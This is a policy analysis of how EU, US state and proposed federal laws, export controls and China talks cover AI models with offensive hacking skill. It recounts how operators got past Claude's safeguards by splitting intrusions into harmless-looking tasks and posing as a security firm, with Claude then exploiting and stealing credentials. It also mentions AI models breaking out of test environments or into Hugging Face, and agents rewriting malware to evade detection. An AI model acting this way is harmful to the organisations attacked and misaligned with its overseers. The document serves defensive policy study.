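When a developer publishes a model's weights, companies that could never have trained the model themselves can build on it. Some will make it better at hacking, to sell to defenders or to use themselves. Voluntary arrangements designed around a few large laboratories suit these companies poorly. A law could cover them whether or not they cooperate. But coverage under the frontier AI laws in Europe and the American states depends mainly on a developer's computing power and revenue, so most small companies fall outside those laws too.

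### How a small team gets the capability

The cheapest method is to build an agent system, which is software that gives an existing model tools, divides up the work and checks the results. For example, researchers spent about $1,000 on computing to get the Firefox exploits from GLM-5.3.

The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge gives a fuller record, because the organisers scored the results. Seven teams from universities and security companies competed in the final in August 2025. Their systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The teams were building tools for defence, but an attacker could run the same kind of search. Although the teams relied heavily on closed models, open models have improved a great deal since then.

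A team can also fine-tune an open model on security work, as the winners of that competition did. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score by training it further, but Z.ai has far more money than a start-up, so its result doesn't show what a team could achieve on a small budget. Training a specialised model from scratch is even harder, because a model trained only on security material would lack the general programming skill that hacking requires.

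### What voluntary arrangements ask of a small company

A start-up may have none of the security engineers, lawyers or government-relations staff that a large developer has. The US review framework also reportedly limits which employees can use a submitted model, so a company with 15 staff and one model might have to stop much of its work for up to 30 days, while a large developer could carry on with its other products.

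Small companies also have trouble finding out what the unpublished framework requires. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller and open-source labs feared the framework would entrench closed models. Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model, and worried that customers would prefer closed products that looked "government-approved".

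The exemption for open models spares their developers a costly review, though nobody has shown that customers are switching because of it. Still, a company cannot plan around rules it has not seen, and publishing them would cost the government little.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that level. Article 55 of the Act requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure from attack. The accompanying code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, lists offensive hacking among the risks to assess.

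The Act exempts open-source models from some requirements, but PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* notes that these exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that gives away the weights of such a model therefore still has to assess its dangers.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

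In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers only if those fail. Starting with discussions may get quick cooperation from a company that wants to stay in the European market, but it would achieve little with one that ignores the Commission's letters.

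### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws use a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and apply their main duties only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The first of the three, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), supplied most of the wording for the other two. New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It then cut these to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

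Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. It was the first state to require annual independent third-party audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the earliest date for those audits.

| Law | Threshold | Duty concerning cyber risk | Published weights | Maximum penalty |
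|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No exemption for models with systemic risk | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California | 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, including unsupervised cyberattacks | Same duties as for other releases | $1 million per violation |
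| New York, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | Same as California | Same as California, plus an annual independent audit | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon can count. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who chooses the target and steers the model when it gets stuck is arguably supervising it, so a company might leave that risk out of its plan. The definition also excludes a thousand separate ransomware attacks that cost $2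 million each, because no single incident would reach $1 billion.

The reporting rules are narrow too. California's law requires a developer to report stolen weights or loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is hurt, or if the case meets another part of the definition. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the intrusion would probably not have counted as a loss of control. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition but require reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

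The state laws count publishing weights as deployment, because they define "deploy" to include making a model available for copying or modification. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model, but the laws don't stop it from releasing a dangerous one. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must still publish a basic report and disclose critical incidents. But the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller one could ignore these duties without risking those fines.

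### Three hypothetical developers

Three examples of AI developers are an American start-up that fine-tunes an open model for hacking, a Chinese firm that publishes the weights of a powerful model, and a large American company that sells access to a closed one.

| Developer | EU AI Act | State laws | Who could make it comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| US start-up | Probably not covered | Not covered | US authorities, but only under other laws |
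| Chinese firm | Covered above 10^25 operations if it offers the model in the EU | Covered only above 10^26 operations, with the main penalties only above $500 million revenue | The EU, if the firm has business there to lose |
| Frontier company | Covered | Covered | The EU and the states |

Suppose the start-up spends $200,000 on processors that rent for $2 an hour and each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. It gets 100,000 hours of computing, or about 1.4 × 10^23 operations. Under EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original figure is unknown, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). To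 reach that limit, the start-up would have to spend about $4.6 million, 23 times its budget.

The one-third threshold is indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a smaller change was significant. But the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

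The state laws count fine-tuning as well as original training, but California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, 10^26 operations themselves. Modifying a very large model that someone else trained is therefore not enough to qualify. At the prices above, 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million, so the start-up is outside the frontier laws, even though American authorities could easily find its offices and staff. They could still prosecute it under ordinary criminal law if it knowingly helped an attacker.

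EU law can cover the Chinese firm, but enforcing it may be difficult. The EU's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and refusing a request for information can lead to a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed the code of practice, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, but the Act binds companies that don't sign. Alibaba has a reason to comply because it could lose European customers, but a laboratory with no staff or assets in Europe could ignore a fine. Even if that laboratory obeyed an order to withdraw a model, copies would remain on other people's computers.

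New York's law applies to models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A downloaded copy running on a server in Manhattan might bring the Chinese firm under the law, if the model and the firm's revenue were large enough. The attorney general would then have to collect any penalty, up to $1 million, from a company in Beijing.

All four laws cover the frontier company, and it has good reason to obey them. If its worldwide turnover were $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million. A state fine of $1 million would hardly matter to it, though a public lawsuit might. The company probably already belongs to the voluntary arrangements. Unlike those arrangements, the laws still bind the company when a competitor releases first, and it risks a penalty if it misleads the public about its precautions.

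California's legislature foresaw part of the gap. Its law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. From January 2027 the state must review the law's definitions every year, but the law directs that review towards well-resourced developers and models at the frontier. The state could therefore keep the definitions up to date for the largest companies without ever extending them to start-ups.

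A computing threshold low enough to cover the start-up would also cover a huge number of harmless models. A law could instead apply to any model that scores above a certain level on hacking tests, but it would then also cover the tools that defenders use.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Governments have already tried to regulate hacking tools based on their function. In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinates export controls, agreed to restrict exports connected with "intrusion software". They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The controls covered systems for creating, delivering and directing such software, and the technology for developing it.

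Defenders rely on much of the same technology. A researcher who reports a flaw to a foreign company may need to send a working exploit, and penetration testers carry attack tools across borders. When the US Commerce Department proposed a broad version of the controls in May 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of export licences. After receiving hundreds of comments, the department dropped the proposal and sought changes to the international text.

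That American rule, which would have caused much of the harm researchers predicted, never took effect. But other countries had already adopted the controls, and some defensive work suffered. In September 2015, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal risk under Japan's rules. These contests pay researchers to demonstrate exploits so that manufacturers can fix the flaws.

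In December 2017, the members exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. Katie Moussouris, who later criticised Gold Eagle's staffing, helped negotiate the changes. The United States issued its own rule in October 2021, effective the following March. The rule allows most cybersecurity exports without a licence but keeps restrictions on certain countries and government users. Defenders waited four years for the international exemptions and more than eight for the American rule to take effect.

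A law on AI models that can write exploits could face a similar delay. The exemptions would also be hard to replicate for open weights. An exemption for vulnerability disclosure works because a researcher sends an exploit to a known company for a stated purpose, whereas someone who publishes weights makes them available to everyone and cannot tell which downloads are for defence. China does not belong to the arrangement, so an agreement on models among the same members would not have covered Chinese developers.

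### Proposals for mandatory federal testing

Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered mandatory reviews before settling on the voluntary system. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, welcomed the order but wanted to make such monitoring compulsory. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have a bill that would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to it before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

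A compulsory test would end the government's reliance on companies' goodwill and remove the commercial disadvantage for a company that agrees to wait. The largest developers now support some version of this. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares two proposals from June. OpenAI proposed requiring CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release, without the power to block them, and letting developers go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

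Khan doubts that the government is ready for OpenAI's plan. Testers lack agreed evaluation methods even for hacking, and under the plan CAISI would develop methods with the companies it evaluates. The requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough people and equipment to keep up with every release. Khan also warns that evaluations and audits could be a "tollbooth" for a start-up trying to join the leading developers, depending on where Congress set the threshold and who paid. She suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

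Others object to any compulsory checkpoint because it could delay defenders as well as attackers. The James Madison Institute has also warned that officials would use it as a political tool. The government's treatment of Anthropic in June lends some support to that warning. But it is also a reason to pass a statute, because Congress could specify the evidence officials need and give companies a way to appeal.

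### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a different kind of bill in July, the FRONTIER Act. It relies on outside verification and emergency powers and does not require a government test before each release. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office, one of the bill's sponsors, Erin Houchin, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

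The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duty, all for developers of models above 10^26 operations. Every such developer would have to publish transparency reports and report critical incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to judge continuously whether their precautions were adequate.

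The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order based on new findings. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court, and violations could cost up to $10 million a day. Federal officials could not restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way. This might prevent a repeat of the June export directive, unless officials gave a different reason.

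The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers hacking more fully than the state laws do. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk can arise when a model helps someone develop a "cyber weapon", even if a person directs the attack. But the bill's definitions don't explain that term, which could recreate the Wassenaar problem. The help must also be "not publicly available", so a company might argue that its closed model adds no such risk once an open model offers the same help.

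Incident reporting would also be broader. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four kinds of critical incident can cover events that cause no harm, and it reads the bill as requiring a report within 72 hours whenever a model escapes its test environment. The bill also lists releasing a model's weights as a change that may require a new risk assessment. An emergency order could stop a planned release but could not recall weights that were already public.

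King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensed verifiers could adapt as models change, while fixed technical standards would soon go out of date. That is a sensible reason to keep test details out of a statute. But the bill would still not cover the start-up, and it lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. A Chinese laboratory with modest revenue and heavy spending could fall into the middle level, though collecting a fine from it would be no easier than under the state laws.

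The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a similar provision drew strong opposition when Obernolte and Trahan released a draft in June. Khan's criticism of OpenAI's plan applies here too. If Congress displaces state laws before the federal system works, nobody enforces either. The FRONTIER Act gives large developers a year to publish their frameworks and start audits, so there could be a gap in enforcement if state rules lapse before then.

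### Prospects in the new Congress

LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The same applies to Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

Democrats will then control both houses, and WilmerHale expects a sharp increase in AI legislation. After the election, the firm counted 256 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate. Democrats would need five Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take about 34 Republican votes in the House and 12 in the Senate. Trump postponed his own order in May because he feared it would slow American companies, so he may well resist compulsory testing. Audits have better prospects, since the accord he signed in September already calls for them.

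Congress can begin hearings without the president's signature. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to examine companies' own testing, whether CAISI has the staff and independence to do its work, and which American companies host Chinese open-weight models. Congress can summon those hosts far more easily than the models' developers in China.

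## State-backed developers and state users

American law constrains foreign intelligence services even less than it constrains Chinese developers. But "state-backed" AI hacking covers several situations, and voluntary arrangements are more useful in some than in others. The table lists four of them.

| Situation | Who controls the model | What voluntary engagement could mean |
|---|---|---|
| A private Chinese company publishes weights | The company until release, then nobody | Outside testing, filtered training data, a delay before release |
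| A company has state funding or duties to the state | The company, under possible state pressure | The same promises, as long as the government tolerates them |
| A state agency builds or adapts its own model | The agency | An agreement between governments |
| A state's hackers use another company's hosted model | The company that hosts it | Monitoring, account bans and warnings to victims |

### Private companies and state-backed companies

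Moonshot has shown that a Chinese company can take voluntary precautions. It removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, and British and American testers examined Kimi K3 before its weights were public. A company that wants foreign customers has a commercial reason to keep taking such precautions.

Few leading Chinese developers are entirely independent of the state. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's select committee on China, found that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help these developers sustain heavy losses. China's State Council has also called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", so a developer that withheld its weights on safety grounds might be working against national policy. But state funding does not prove that officials ordered any particular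 release, and Z.ai was able to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. Rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within two days. The same rules forbid anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. A Chinese developer whose model found a zero-day in American software could tell the software company, but would probably break the rules by telling AISI or Gold Eagle.

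American sanctions also make cooperation harder. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to it. The House Select Committee on China (2025) urged the Pentagon to add more firms to its list of companies that aid China's military, which already included Tencent. A company that expects sanctions whatever it does has less reason to show its models to American testers, though the sanctions may be justified.

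### A state's own models

There is little public evidence about models that state agencies run themselves, because an agency has no reason to announce one. According to a press report cited by Republic World (2025), a Chinese military procurement site listed many requests for tools based on DeepSeek's models between April and October 2025. The requests show what the military wanted to buy, but not that it received a hacking tool or that DeepSeek was involved, since a contractor could have built the tools from the published weights.

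Developers' promises do not cover an army that adapts an open model. The army does not need the developer's permission, and it will not send the adapted model to a foreign institute for testing.

### The campaign that used Claude

The best-documented example of state use involved an American commercial model. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

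The hackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and connected it to standard open-source hacking tools. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. The operators also told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were running a defensive test.

Claude then surveyed the target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit them. In one example, this took one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, tested where they worked and moved between machines. It searched databases, sorted the stolen information by intelligence value and wrote up the operation so that another team could take over. People approved the use of stolen passwords and the final choice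 of data to steal.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, according to Anthropic's shorter account. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.

The model was also unreliable. Its output included exaggerated findings, passwords that did not work and public information presented as secret. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

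### Doubts about Anthropic's account

The 80 to 90% figure leaves out some of the hardest work. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the framework and that this was the most difficult part. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. On that estimate, Claude let a few skilled operators do much more, but the campaign still needed them.

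Outside researchers could not check much of the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has hit them. He added that the techniques were standard and that defenders could already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had actually sped up compared with ordinary tools.

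*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) suggests that Claude's false reports might explain the low success rate. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes a harsher critic, the researcher Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt". Anthropic does sell security tools and benefits when people think its models are powerful. But the disclosure also showed that its safeguards had failed, which counts against Card's explanation.

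The attribution to China also rests partly on evidence Anthropic has kept private. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and a choice of targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. China's foreign ministry said China does not support hacking. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could have built something privately. She speculated that the group wanted Washington to notice.

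The criticisms cast more doubt on whether this was a new kind of attack than on whether it happened. A few successes out of 30 may be a poor rate, but Anthropic says the victims included major technology companies and government agencies, and a spy may need to breach only one of those. Later cases suggest that the method was useful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted the same method, and that free frameworks now reproduce much of the software GTG-1002 had to build.

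### What a hosted model reveals

Anthropic could investigate GTG-1002 because every request passed through its service. Over ten days, the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and passed information to the authorities. It then improved its classifiers. Anthropic could not have done any of this if the group had run downloaded weights.

A 2026 case shows how much a developer can learn about an attacker who uses its model. Anthropic linked a Russian-speaking operator to the group Midnight Blizzard and identified more than 20 organisations the operator had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operator's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rewrote the malware until it went undetected. The operator also took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach guests connected with Ukraine. Anthropic could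 describe the targets, malware and working methods because the operator had used Claude at every stage.

This visibility did not prevent harm. GTG-1002 broke into several organisations before the bans, and the Russian operator stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. In a separate criminal case, attackers used a stolen access key for about three weeks. A banned group can also switch models. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes an espionage campaign that used both Claude Code and DeepSeek V4-Pro against governments in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan. Investigators at the security company Hunt.io reconstructed the campaign from 13 servers in Hong Kong that held stolen source code, attack scripts and the operators' logs. Finding such servers takes skill and some luck, whereas Anthropic routinely keeps records of its own service.

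Chinese state groups already seem to use DeepSeek's models heavily. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, says state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). The groups prefer DeepSeek because of its strong performance, low cost and relatively weak restrictions on hacking, according to BigGo Finance's *中国系国家ハッカー、DeepSeek AI活用で攻撃量が倍増＝研究者* (2026). The increase may have had other causes too, because groups that were already expanding may have been the quickest to adopt AI.

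Some of these groups may use DeepSeek's hosted service rather than downloaded weights. DeepSeek could then ban them as Anthropic does, although it might be reluctant to act against its own government's hackers.

A user may not know which model is answering. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. One of those customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance footage of a person under observation. A state user who thought the model was Chinese may therefore have sent material to an American company.

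Attacks are also getting harder to attribute. Anthropic warns that an attack's sophistication is no longer reliable evidence that a state is behind it, since individuals can now run campaigns that used to require a skilled team. The attackers who breached several of South Korea's largest financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The tools' origin does not show whether the attackers worked for a government or were even in China.

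### Governments as reviewers and users

Governments want AI hacking capability to steal secrets, prepare for war and watch their opponents, the same reasons they have long collected zero-days. They also have banks, hospitals and power grids to protect, so they would prefer that criminals did not have it. A government may therefore support limits on publishing models while refusing any limit on what its own agencies build.

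This applies to the United States too. The NSA protects government systems, but it also breaks into computers to collect foreign intelligence. Since 2010 its director has led US Cyber Command, which conducts military hacking. The same director decides which models the June order covers. An agency could use the government's early access to find flaws and keep some of them for its own operations.

This worry has a precedent in the 2017 leak of a Windows exploit widely attributed to the NSA, which had apparently kept the flaw secret for years. The WannaCry attack then used the exploit to spread through hospitals and companies around the world. Microsoft had issued a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it, but much of that process is secret.

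None of this shows that officials have misused a review. The NSA's offensive experience makes it a better judge of what a model could do. An agency that wanted to use a model could often buy access later. The conflict of interest matters most to companies and governments that have to trust a review they can't see. An American ally might wonder whether officials delayed a model to protect the public or to use it first. A Chinese company would be foolish to give American officials an unreleased model on those terms, as would an American company giving one to China's Ministry of State Security.

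A civilian body with no hacking mission could run the tests, with NSA specialists advising it. The government could also commit to telling software makers about every flaw the testers find, and to publishing how many it reported. Britain's AISI is closer to this model, since it is part of the science ministry.

### China's rules and company commitments

China regulates hosted AI services more closely than published weights. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures mainly concern content and arguably do not cover a company that publishes weights for people abroad to download. A separate safety framework, which a Chinese standards committee first issued in 2024, lists AI-assisted cyberattacks among the risks, but companies do not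 have to follow it.

Chinese companies have also made promises. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Z.ai joined Western developers in pledging not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below a threshold. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments on matters such as testing and transparency. Z.ai's 2026 framework for open-weight models is more specific. But each company still judges its own releases, and the promises did not prevent Z.ai from publishing a model that could build complete exploits.

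Beijing could impose a stricter policy, and has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. That would slow the spread of hacking capability to criminals abroad. It would also leave the Chinese state with models that nobody outside China could examine, so foreign defenders would know less about what they faced.

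### Talks between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and China agreed to new talks on AI safety. Former US officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) thought the talks could give Washington useful information about China's progress and weaknesses. By September, US officials reportedly planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks (Stan, 2026, *What the US-China AI talks are really about*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, called that month's exchanges candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

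Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington for two days without reaching a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). They agreed to continue talks, with another round due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

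Even a basic channel for explaining incidents to other governments could be valuable. If the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. A quick explanation could have prevented retaliation if Beijing had believed it. But the sender would have to admit an embarrassing failure, and a state caught hacking could use the same channel to falsely blame a runaway model.

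An agreement could go further where each side can check what the other does. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so a promise not to publish models above a certain hacking score is easy to verify, but only after a violation is irreversible. Letting both countries' testers examine a model before its weights are released would solve that problem. British and American testers have already done this with Kimi K3. A minimum wait between a model's hosted launch and the release of its weights would be even easier to check, because both dates are public.

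A promise to stop state hacking would be much harder to verify. Neither government would open its intelligence agencies to inspectors, and *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish. A realistic agreement would therefore cover the spread of models to everyone else, where the two governments' interests overlap most.

### Chip controls as a brake

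The United States can also slow Chinese developers without their agreement by restricting exports of advanced chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated its power from its cooling equipment and then worked out which chips it probably held. They put its computing capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, or about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

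The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. It also compares single sites rather than countries, but Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still a small fraction of what Colossus 2 has now. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), Somala and Bye also expect Huawei to produce only about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

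But a site with 7% of the capacity can still train a powerful model. If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, Horinger at full capacity could complete 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, in about 36 days. Colossus 2 would need less than three days. An American developer with that extra capacity can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers at the same time. Chip controls therefore probably lengthen the lag, but they have not stopped Chinese developers from matching closed models after several months.

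Developers in China have also had ways around the controls, including smuggling Nvidia chips, renting chips in data centres outside China, and distilling American models, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Parekh writes that Washington and American labs acted against all three in November. The US government could also weaken the controls itself by allowing chip exports. The think tank CFR calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

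Chip controls do much less to stop anyone from using a finished model. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses. AISI's tests on "The Last Ones" had a limit of 100 million tokens per run. A run of that length takes about 2 × 10^19 operations if the model uses 100 billion parameters at a time. A training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations takes 500,000 times as many. This figure is rough because it leaves out the extra work of handling long texts, but prices give a similar result. At the rental prices used earlier for the start-up, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million. That would pay for about 330,000 attack runs at $42 each, the cost of a successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

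At that price, an attacker could make ten attempts on each of 30 targets, the number of targets in the 2025 campaign, for less than $13,000. Real networks would often take more work than AISI's ranges, but a state could afford to spend a hundred times that amount. The attacker would also need at least 64 processors, the minimum Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. Horinger has about 113,000 chips. If they performed as well as the processors Moonshot recommends, the site could run more than 1,700 copies of the model, each handling many tasks at once.

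Attackers need chips that run models well, and these are not always the best chips for training. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, may be better than the H100 at running models, although it is worse at training them. Smaller models also need less computing power, and *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites recent research in which small models that people can run locally achieved competitive results in penetration testing. Chip controls can delay the next Chinese model, but a state that already has the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than enough computing power to use them.

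## Measures that do not depend on developers' consent

Once an attacker has downloaded a model, its developer's consent matters much less. Governments can still test the same weights, cloud companies can refuse to rent computers to the attacker, and organisations can secure the systems the attacker wants to enter.

| Measure | Who acts | Authority | What it can stop | Effect on an attacker with downloaded weights |
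|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing released models | Government institutes | None needed for public weights | Nothing directly, but it warns defenders | None |
| Customer checks and monitoring | Cloud and model-hosting companies | Their own terms of service | Abuse of their own services | Has to hide, move or buy hardware |
| Controls built into chips | Chipmakers and governments | Mostly still to be written | Large unapproved computing jobs | Little, especially on existing chips |
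| Limits on Chinese models | US government | Purchasing rules for its own agencies | Use by agencies and their suppliers | Almost none |
| Criminal enforcement | Police and prosecutors | Existing criminal law | Attackers they can identify and arrest | Risk of prison |
| Security baselines | Owners of the systems | Binding on US agencies, mostly advice for companies | Attacks through common weaknesses | Fewer ways in, whichever model they use |

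### Testing released models as a warning

Government testers can download an open-weight model like anyone else. Their results may help an attacker choose a model, but defenders can also use them to learn what kind of attack to expect, and the results are more useful the sooner they appear.

| Model | Weights published | Tester | Results | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | CAISI | 8 July | 22 days |
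| Kimi K3 | 27 July (planned) | UK AISI and CAISI | 23 July | 4 days before the weights |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | CAISI | 17 September | 20 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | 63 days |
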